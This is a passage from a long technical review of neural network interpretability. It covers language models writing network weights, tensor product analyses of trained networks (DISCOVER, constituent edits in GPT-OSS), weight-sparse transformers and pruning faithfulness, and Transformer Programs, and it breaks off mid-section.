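*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compared several of these skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 for writing networks from scratch and 0.40 for repairing existing ones. When asked to tell impossible repairs from difficult ones, the Claude models did no better than guessing. The scores may be somewhat low because the benchmark gives 0 to any run its automatic audit flags, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs.

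### How far the method has been scaled

The largest network that Astra wrote in the original post, using Python, plays Go on a 9-by-9 board and has 1,480,274 weights. Before any practice, the network won 26–43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. When Astra had 50 runs of the network to learn from, this rose to 70–79%. According to *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station* (2026), Astra kept a change only if the network won more practice games. This is an effective way to improve play, but Astra may have kept some weights because they worked, without understanding why.

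The number of weights is a poor measure of how difficult a network was to write. In one of Mehta and colleagues' control sessions, Opus wrote a question classifier with 207 million parameters that was just a huge list of rules. A transformer may not be the best place for such rules. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports that language models, when free to design the architecture, chose a table with one fact in each row. The table was more accurate than the best transformer the same model wrote and had about 1,800 times fewer parameters. The model could also explain what each entry meant and correct a wrong one. Ordinary trained language models were still more accurate than the table.

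Language models have successfully edited much larger networks than they have written. Astra changed 131,072 weights (0.016%) of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small trained language model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit mostly stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, so the model must already have had the mathematical ability.

Mehta and colleagues found that their agents combined familiar methods and did not invent new ones. The networks for English and for brain activity had only a few stages of processing. Trained networks build up features over many layers, and no one yet knows how to write a network that does this without training.

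## Tensor products found in trained networks

In most of the readable networks so far, a person, a compiler or a language model put the symbols there. Smolensky suggested in 1990 that ordinary training might produce symbols without being designed to, though he thought networks were still too weak to learn representations of language. In August 2026 he tested the idea with R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos and Tal Linzen in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the hidden states that encode a network's input with the output of a tensor product formula, and the network's answers hardly changed.

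### Fitting a formula to a network

The researchers call their method DISCOVER. Their main example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder converts the list into 64 activation values, and its decoder writes the reversed list from those values alone. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every new list correctly. The 64 values must therefore record which letters are in the list and where they are, but no one designed the way they do this.

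DISCOVER starts with a guess about the roles. The fillers are obviously the letters, but a network could keep track of positions in several ways. For the list Q M Z C, the researchers considered these:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from the end | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Two-way | first, and fourth from the end | second, and third from the end | third, and second from the end | fourth, and last |
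| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

The neighbour roles are the ones Rumelhart and McClelland used for sounds in the past-tense model.

The researchers then give each letter and each role a vector of 20 numbers. For any list, they multiply each letter's vector by its role's vector and add up the resulting grids, as in Smolensky's original scheme. One more step turns the 400 numbers in the grid into 64:

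*h* ≈ *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here *h* is the encoder's final hidden state, the *f*s and *r*s are the letter and role vectors, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The weights *W* and the constants *b* are the same for every list. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the real hidden states. The formula includes *W* because a network might store a tensor product in a stretched or rotated form, in which no single unit has a meaning of its own.

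Finally, they remove the encoder and give the formula's output to the decoder without retraining it. With two-way roles, the decoder wrote the correct list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first. Roles that ignore order also did badly.

In a tensor product, a letter's contribution doesn't depend on which other letters are in the list. The codes for four lists of the same length must therefore satisfy QMZ − QST + VST = VMZ, because everything except V, M and Z cancels. The network's training didn't require its codes to satisfy this equation, so the tensor product's success was not inevitable. The number of adjustable values doesn't explain the result either, because there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 two-way roles.

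### When networks learn positions

The researchers repeated the experiment with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. One design was a transformer whose decoder could see only one vector, so that vector had to encode the whole list. With two-way roles, mean accuracy was above 0.99 for 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task. The exception was this transformer when reversing lists, at 0.973.

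They also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. Roles that ignore order now gave a reasonably good fit. The networks seem to encode positions much more strongly when the task requires them.

Earlier results show that the method can fail. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* and applied it to recurrent networks that copied lists of digits. For networks that read from left to right, two-way roles gave an accuracy above 0.99, left-to-right roles 0.87 and right-to-left roles 0.11. But none of the six role schemes tested worked well for networks that read the digits in both directions. Those networks copied only 83% of the lists correctly, so they may never have learned a reliable code for order.

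McCoy and colleagues also examined four networks that encoded English sentences. On most tests, a formula that ignored word order approximated these networks about as well as any other formula. This seems to favor eliminativism, but it may reflect the training tasks of the time, since a network can often classify a film review as positive or negative without representing who did what to whom.

### What a full stop remembers

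A large language model has no single vector that must hold a whole sentence, because it produces one vector per token at every layer. The researchers guessed that the vector at the full stop might summarise the sentence, since by then the model has first processed all of it. They tested seven models with public weights, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They chose models that fitted on a single graphics processor, so all seven are far smaller than today's leading models.

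A separate decoder was trained for each model to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector, and a single wrong word counted as a failure. The decoders correctly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", and usually more than 85% of word lists and more than half of complex sentences.

DISCOVER then fitted the same vectors. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the formula's vectors gave perfect accuracy on the simple sentences. For complex sentences, two-way word positions worked much better as roles than grammatical roles such as "adjective describing the subject", even when a new decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. At the full stop, these models apparently encode word order better than grammar.

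The decoder in these experiments is separate from the language model. Its success shows that the full stop's vector contains this structure, but the language model might not use it.

### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

The researchers therefore fitted a formula to GPT-OSS and had GPT-OSS itself answer six kinds of problem: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence. They replaced the vectors for every token of the problem at all 25 layers. Only the instructions and worked examples, which never varied, kept their original vectors.

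In the best formula, each token's vector also includes every earlier token of the problem, and each role combines two positions. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" includes "spy" in a role that means roughly "the subject, as seen from the object". GPT-OSS's largest drop in accuracy with this formula was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Formulas in which each vector represented only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine information from several tokens. On the three sentence tasks, however, plain two-way positions did almost as well as grammatical ones.

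The arithmetic result also shows a limit of the method, which can reveal how GPT-OSS can hold a problem in its hidden states but not which steps it takes to solve it. A sum of separate contributions can't store the product of every possible pair of numbers, because a product depends on both numbers together. If GPT-OSS had already multiplied 3 × −4 before it began to answer, the formula would have erased the result. GPT-OSS still usually answered correctly, so it must have been able to multiply the numbers afterwards, using the formula's vectors.

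### Editing one part of a structure

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can change one part of a structure and leave the rest alone. To change Q M Z into Q M U, they subtract the vector for Z in its role and add the vector for U in the same role:

new state = old state − *W*(*f*_Z ⊗ *r*) + *W*(*f*_U ⊗ *r*)

If the interpretation is right, the reversing network should now output U M Q. The researchers call this edit constituent surgery. It changes all the activations slightly, so no single unit has to stand for a letter. It worked almost every time on the small networks.

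The researchers tested 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3% succeeded. One kind replaced a number. If GPT-OSS has read −2 + 3 × −4 and the edit changes the 3 to an 8, the answer should change from −14 to −34. These edits worked 97.8% of the time. Another kind kept a word and changed its role. If GPT-OSS has read "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and the edit moves the adjective, it should behave as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These edits worked 98% of the time, and edits that moved a whole relative clause worked 95.8%.

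These edits changed every vector that should contain a trace of the word. When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in the word's own vectors and its position in the structure across many tokens.

An edit that moves an adjective might follow grammar, or it might just move the adjective a certain number of words. The researchers separated these possibilities with pairs of sentences such as:

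- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" in front of "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth. The moves differ grammatically because "librarian" is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the object in the other. If only word positions mattered, an edit designed for one sentence should work on the other. When the task was to put such sentences into the present tense, matching edits always worked and mismatched ones never did. The result was less clear for adjectives that moved towards the start of sentences with relative clauses, where mismatched edits still worked 39% or 61% of the time, depending on the sentence. GPT-OSS therefore encodes these sentences mostly by grammar and partly by word order.

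Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, obtained similar results with standard interpretability methods. One was activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs, as Gupta and colleagues did with compiled circuits. Zhang and McCoy calculated the replacement vector from a fitted formula instead of copying it from a run on another sentence. In three language models, the effects at different layers and positions were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999. They also derived probes for a sentence's subject, verb and object from the same kind of formula, and most were nearly as accurate as probes trained for the purpose.

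### Pairs the formula has never seen

Suppose a network uses one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". DISCOVER could still fit it, because the grid may have enough room to give every pair its own vector. The edits would work too, since they only swap one pair for another. But the network would only have a list of pairs, with no reusable symbol for cats.

To rule this out, the researchers withheld some pairs of letter and position from DISCOVER. For example, they never gave it a list with A in first place, so it had to construct the vector for "A in first place" from A in other places and other letters in first place. They did give these pairs to the network itself, because they were testing how it represents familiar combinations.

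DISCOVER could get some lists right by elimination. If the list is A M C D Q W, and A, C and D are in positions they never occupied in the training lists, the formula may contain nothing useful about these three letter-position pairs. A decoder might still place M, Q and W correctly and then guess how A, C and D fill the three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill them, so it would be right one time in six. With *n* unseen pairs, the chance is 1/*n*!, which is 1 for one pair, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. A test with only one unseen pair is therefore uninformative, because elimination always gives the right answer, but elimination hardly helps with four or five.

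DISCOVER clearly outperformed the baseline in 11 of the 12 small-network settings, usually by a wide margin. The exception was an ordinary transformer that took letters alternately from the two ends. DISCOVER also outperformed the baseline at the middle layer of all seven language models, though in some models it did not do so at the first layer.

In GPT-OSS, the method succeeded on every task except arithmetic. When the researchers tuned it on arithmetic problems with two unseen pairs, its accuracy was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from elimination. The tuning data included only seven of the ten digits in each place, which may be too few to infer a pattern from. Or GPT-OSS may represent numbers less uniformly than words.

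The researchers built two kinds of control network to check the test. One encoded lists with a true tensor product, and the other gave every pair of letter and position its own random vector. They trained only the decoder in each, and both copied lists with more than 99% accuracy. DISCOVER fitted both well when its training data included all the pairs. On pairs left out of its training data, it succeeded with the tensor product networks and failed completely with the others.

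Given these controls, the 99.98% for list reversal shows only that an additive formula fits the hidden states, since a network with no reusable symbols could have scored just as well. The evidence for reusable symbols comes from the unseen pairs.

To find them, DISCOVER also needed a penalty that encourages it to use fewer dimensions for its filler and role vectors. When five pairs were unseen, it got 0% right on full-stop vectors from three language models without the penalty, and between 86% and 90% with it. The adjustment seems fair, because the penalty can't create a pattern that the network lacks, and the researchers chose its strength using different unseen pairs from those in the final test. But the need for it means that a good fit can miss reusable structure that a network has.

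Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied a transformer trained only on the moves of Othello games, which earlier researchers had found keeps track of the whole board. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible contents of a square (the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing) as fillers. Their probe read the board with 99% accuracy. When they edited squares, the model's predicted moves matched the new board almost perfectly.

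Lee and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on artificial data, consisting of sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and content. The probe again reached 99%, although these vectors had no shared structure. The vectors the probe learned for the squares are better evidence. When the probe was trained on the real model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial data. Even so, they declined to claim that the model itself represents the board as a tensor product.

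### Approximate symbols

DISCOVER concludes that trained networks contain symbols, but only approximately. This is limitivism, the position Smolensky had defended since 1988. Its results count against eliminative connectionism as Pinker and Prince defined it, because eliminativists expected nobody to find a principled mapping from network states to symbol structures. The evidence that the symbols are only approximate is more open to question.

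One of their arguments is that the edits in GPT-OSS worked 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. But an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or DISCOVER learned slightly wrong vectors. In the small networks, where the roles are easier to guess, edits almost never failed.

Their other argument uses the decoder that reconstructs complex sentences from full stops. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it got 71% of sentences right from the real vectors and 96% from DISCOVER's imitations, although it was trained only on real ones. The researchers think that the real vectors are noisy versions of a tensor product, and that the decoder learned to rely on the tensor product, so it does better when DISCOVER provides a clean copy.

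The decoder must rely on something very close to the tensor product, or it would have failed on the imitations. But DISCOVER builds each imitation from the sentence itself, with every word in the right place, whereas GPT-OSS may have lost some of the words by the time it reaches the full stop. Suppose that in a quarter of sentences the full stop's vector contained no trace of one adjective and was otherwise a perfect tensor product. The decoder would fail on most of those sentences but succeed on their imitations, because the imitations include the adjective. We therefore can't tell from the gap in accuracy whether the symbols are blurred or some of them are missing.

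Zhang and McCoy's measurements help here, because they compare the vectors directly. They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef" and calculated how much of the variation between vectors the formula explains:

| Networks | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Six small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists | 83–99% |
| Three models designed to encode sentences | 90–94% |
| Three language models, at the full stop | 64–74% |

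The 83% figure is for a network that reverses lists, and its decoder was still right every time when given the formula's vectors. A network can therefore depart noticeably from a tensor product without behaving any less symbolically. A limitivist would expect such departures, but an implementationalist could reply that voltages in an ordinary computer also vary without affecting the program.

In the language models, the formula leaves 26–36% of the variation unexplained, even for these very simple sentences. Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to build a sparse autoencoder, which can represent each pair of word and role at varying strengths, whereas in the formula a pair is either present or absent. These autoencoders reproduced 98–99% of the variation in the same language models. This suggests that most of the unexplained variation consists of differences in how strongly the models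 represent each pair. If so, the symbols are present to varying degrees, which supports limitivism better than either of the original arguments. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a language model's vectors may vary mainly along a few directions, and the autoencoder's 159 features could capture those directions regardless of what they represent.

None of this evidence shows that networks come closer to symbol systems as some quantity grows or shrinks, which is what the "limit" in limitivism refers to. The 2026 paper leaves open whether that quantity is the amount of training, the size of the network, its numerical precision or something else. A simple test would be to apply DISCOVER to one kind of network at several sizes and stages of training, and see whether the unexplained variation shrinks. Pythia, one of the seven language models, comes from a family that its makers released for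 this kind of comparison.

### Which roles, and which code

DISCOVER depends on a person to propose the roles, which is easy for lists and harder for anything less familiar. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version that learns the roles itself. It was applied to a network that translates commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The best hand-chosen role scheme reproduced the network's behaviour on 44% of commands, while the learned roles reproduced it on 94.8%. A researcher who had tried only the hand-chosen schemes might have concluded that the network had no symbolic structure.

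Learned roles have no names, so Soulos and colleagues had to study which words received which role and write an algorithm that predicts the assignments. The learned roles could also blend. When they forced each word into exactly one role, accuracy fell to 81.7%, but it recovered to 92.4% after they fitted a new formula to those fixed roles.

A successful fit doesn't show which roles a network uses. Two-way roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that counts only from the left. DISCOVER could give the same vector to "third, and last" and "third, and second from the end". To find the network's actual roles, the researchers would have had to simplify the formula until it stopped working, which they did not attempt.

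The fit doesn't identify the method of binding either, because with suitable vectors and weights the formula can reproduce all the major vector symbolic architectures, including Plate's holographic representations and binary spatter codes. When DISCOVER succeeds, we learn that the network combines fillers with roles by some kind of multiplication and adds the results, but not whether it uses the full grid of products or a compressed one.

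It is also unclear how networks produce such codes, since most of them contain no operation that computes a tensor product. Explaining this would require tracing how the network gets from the input to the hidden state, but DISCOVER analyzes only the hidden state. A reading based on DISCOVER can therefore do well on three of the tests for a symbolic reading: an explicit map, successful edits and new combinations. But it gives almost no evidence about whether the network's steps match symbolic ones.

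### Symbols and shortcuts

Trained networks often fail on new combinations, which is surprising if they have reusable symbols. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* offers the possible explanation that networks develop orderly codes only for combinations they were trained on. Its example is word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But the system is just a table of vectors, and if "queen" had never appeared in its training data, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. If other networks work similarly, DISCOVER could predict the vector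 for a pair missing from its own training data, as long as the network had been trained on that pair. This would also make the DISCOVER results compatible with Marcus's network, which learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones.

In their review *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024), Russin, Williams and colleagues ask whether modern networks really combine parts by rules or imitate this with "useful but imperfect heuristics". They describe two ways to make networks better at handling new combinations. One is to build suitable assumptions into the architecture. The other is metalearning, in which a network learns how to learn by training on many different tasks. They suggest that training a language model on a huge range of text is partly metalearning, which might explain why language models handle new combinations better than older networks.

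Other researchers study how language models bind items together as they process text. In 2025 Wu, Geiger and Millière examined how a transformer tracks variables in computer code. In 2026 Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger asked how language models retrieve items that a text has linked, and described a mixture of mechanisms. A classical program, by contrast, would normally look up a variable the same way every time. A mixture of mechanisms might still give the right answer in most cases, so accuracy tests alone would not reveal it.

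Language models' reasoning also appears to depend on more than form. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, show content effects, meaning that the subject of an argument influences how well they reason about it. A purely symbolic rule for syllogisms would work equally well with any nouns.

DISCOVER's syllogisms could not have shown such an effect clearly, because nearly all their nouns were occupations, and few people have strong opinions about, for example, whether any gamblers are polite agents. A better test would use arguments of the same form with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and fit one formula to both. If the formula fit both equally well but GPT-OSS still made more errors on the unbelievable ones, the shortcut would probably lie in how the model uses its symbols rather than in how it stores them.

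## Networks trained under constraints that make them readable

Fitting a tensor product formula to a trained network can show what the network stores, but shows little about the steps the network takes. Some researchers have tried to make the steps readable too, by restricting the form of the network while letting training find the weights. A team at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero. Others allowed only components that translate directly into lines of code.

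### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and kept gradually fewer over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest networks. At several points in each layer, they also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the activations.

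A neuron in such a network can read from only a few dimensions, or channels, of the residual stream and write to only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training should tend to give each concept its own channel. Gao and colleagues left one part of the network dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based on the most recent token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

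They then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the network has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for a task, they attached an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, one dimension of a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. A switched-off node stays at its average activation over the training text. In a separate round of training, they searched for the fewest nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, roughly the loss from giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

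The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense networks that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary.

### Three circuits

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

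This is a symbolic reading, although the symbol system has only one variable with two values. The hidden states correspond to the steps of a short program (find the opening mark, fetch its type, write the same type), and Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes by swapping activations. But the reading covers only this task. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use, and some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

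Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far and averages a signal that is on at every opening bracket. A second head responds if the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues call this average the nesting depth, but for the same number of brackets it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the threshold separates the two. In a text of 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the network should treat the nested list as flat.

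Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and both the full network and dense networks of similar ability made it. Stray opening brackets in a comment made the network err in the opposite direction, closing a flat list with two brackets. The confirmed prediction, like Quirke and Barez's about long carries, is strong evidence that the researchers found the real mechanism. But the mechanism is a running average, whereas a symbolic program would keep a count, so one of the labels on this small circuit's parts is only roughly right.

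The third circuit looks like variable binding. If the code contains "current = set()", one head copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". When "current" appears again, a later head finds the position carrying this name and retrieves the type from it. The name works as a role and the type as its filler. However, Gao and colleagues analysed a version of the task in which the variable is always called "current". We don't know whether the same circuit could keep two variables apart. If it could, the variable-binding reading would extend to new combinations of names and types.

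Each of these circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and Gao and colleagues picked tasks whose circuits looked simple.

### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the network worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and improved prediction. Longer training also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

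Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense networks of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3. They also couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the same limit.

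Since the leading models will remain dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse network to explain a dense one. They trained the two networks' hidden states to be translatable into each other before every attention layer and MLP, so a computation could start in one network and finish in the other with nearly the same result. To edit the dense network, they changed one node in the sparse network and translated the change.

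They tried this on a dense network with four layers. When its input contained a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse node for quotation type to "single", and the dense network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. An edit meant to make "return True" look like "while True" also raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply. These edits show that the dense network uses information that the sparse node tracks, but not that it processes that information in the same steps.

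Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing model instead of training a sparse one. They approximate each weight matrix they replace as the product of two sparse matrices, and treat the units between them as possible parts of a circuit. Their circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from competing methods. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, but only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tried. The resulting parts have few connections, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

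### Circuits that pruning can invent

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

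Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the networks they came from. In "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. The full network was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they were almost always wrong on those same-gender sentences. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the full network, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign.

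Switching off thousands of nodes at once leaves many ways to combine the rest, and a search that rewards only small size and right answers may pick a combination the network never used. Drori blamed the pruning method for this problem, not sparse training. Conmy and colleagues had seen something similar when subnetwork probing found circuits in a scrambled network. Drori mostly set the switched-off nodes to zero and thought that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might be more faithful, though the circuits would be larger.

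This objection applies less to the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned network, than to the 16-fold difference in circuit size, which depends entirely on pruning.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual nonzero weights in the MLPs of sparse networks and looked for the inputs on which each weight matters. Their method uses neither pruning nor a chosen task.

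For each weight, the researchers ran the network on ordinary text with the weight intact and again with it set to zero, and measured how much the predictions changed at every token. They gave a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, the places that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. The model wrote up to 100 short Python functions for each weight, all meant to return "true" wherever the weight matters. For one weight, the function only checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

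To score a function, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the function was true. The recovery is the share of the damage that this undoes. They then switched the weight off everywhere except where the function was false, which should undo none of the damage. The share it does undo is the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the network's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true cuts this increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false cuts the increase to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so the function passes the threshold of 0.75. A function also had to be true for no more than half of all tokens. A function that is true at random places scores about the share of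 tokens it covers, so with this limit guessing can't be expected to score above 0.5.

The language model might still have described quirks of the text it saw, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested each chosen function on new text, and then on ten separate samples. They counted a weight as explained only if its average score was reliably high.

| Network | Explained on the original text | Explained on new text | Reliably explained on ten samples |
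|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. By the strictest test, the share of weights explained is about six times as large in the sparse network as in the other. The percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the functions changed them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same.

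Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse network's weights have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, since the same holds for a random matrix of mostly zeros. About 85% or more of the nonzero weights have no reliable explanation.

Some of these may need a richer kind of explanation. One weight in the quotation mark circuit stops the network from closing a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. A function that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. None of the functions could express properties such as whether a token is inside an open string of any length, or whether a word refers to a person.

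The functions are better tested than most labels for a network's parts. But even a perfect score wouldn't make the network readable as symbols, because the functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, had already trained networks that can be converted exactly into Python. As in Tracr's networks, each variable has its own dimensions. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It usually copies the value from a single position, but a special kind of head counts matches instead. Each MLP is a lookup table.

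Gradient descent can't directly optimize all-or-nothing choices, such as which variable a head should read. Friedman and colleagues therefore started each head with a mixture of variables and gradually sharpened the mixture during training until one variable dominated. After training, they kept the most likely option for every choice and translated the network into code.

In the simplest example, the input alternates letters and numbers, and the network has to output the number that followed the current letter earlier. For "b3c4a3c", the answer is 4. The first head writes the previous token at each position, so it writes "c" at the position of the 4. At the final "c", the second head finds the position where the first head wrote "c" and copies the number there.

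This program is a full symbolic reading of the network, in which every state has a name and every step is a line of code. Edits have predictable effects, and the program handles combinations of these letters and numbers that were absent from the training data. But the code implements the rule "find the same letter" as a separate case for each letter, so a new letter would need a new case. Marcus found the same limitation in his copying network.

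Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, describe a program that counts how often each number occurs in a list. It got every answer right on its test set, but when given seven 4s, it computed a count of seven but output six. No training example had required the answer seven, so the program could not output it. The researchers could see this at once because the program was readable. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs.

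Other programs were much harder to read. One is meant to list the numbers in its input from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The program had correctly counted four 4s, but its last step adds up learned scores for each possible answer, and the count of 4s lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. Without this contribution, 3 would have narrowly won second place. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could explain particular mistakes but not the whole method. Although all of the program's states can be decoded, nobody has found a rule that summarises how the scores produce its answers.

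The restrictions also reduce accuracy. Friedman and colleagues got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven small tasks, and their program beat a standard transformer at finding names in news articles, by 76.1 to 70.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points on the hardest version. When Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained programs to add numbers of one or two digits, the best of the initial programs got 75% of the digits right but only 2.7% of the complete answers. Better training data and larger networks raised the share of correct answers to 76%. MicroAdder, which has no such restrictions, adds ten-digit numbers without error.

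Much of the loss comes from the sharpening. At one point in training, an addition network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of sums right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%. The network had apparently learned to rely on the mixtures. Friedman and colleagues noted that they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks their method failed to learn, so the main difficulty is in the training.

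Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, changed the components to make the code shorter. The network's variables are plain numbers, and each small MLP takes only two of them. After training, the researchers check whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as copying the value from one position back, and search for a formula that fits each MLP. This produces a compact symbolic program, but because it is fitted to the parts' behavior, it is not guaranteed to match the network exactly.

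### Programs from ordinary transformers

If the restrictions make training so difficult, it would be better to extract programs from transformers trained in the usual way. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this for small networks in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They proved that a transformer like GPT-2 can be rewritten exactly as a program in a version of RASP if its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, can be replaced by fixed linear ones. The program has a variable for every route that information can take through the layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines.

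An exact translation of 16 million lines is too long to explain anything. Huang and colleagues therefore removed every part that had little effect on the output and, where they could, replaced learned matrices with standard operations such as "key equals query". This left three lines, which add up how often each character occurs, turn the totals into scores, and choose the highest. The researchers accepted a program if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

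They trained the networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method found short programs mainly for networks that still worked on the longer inputs:

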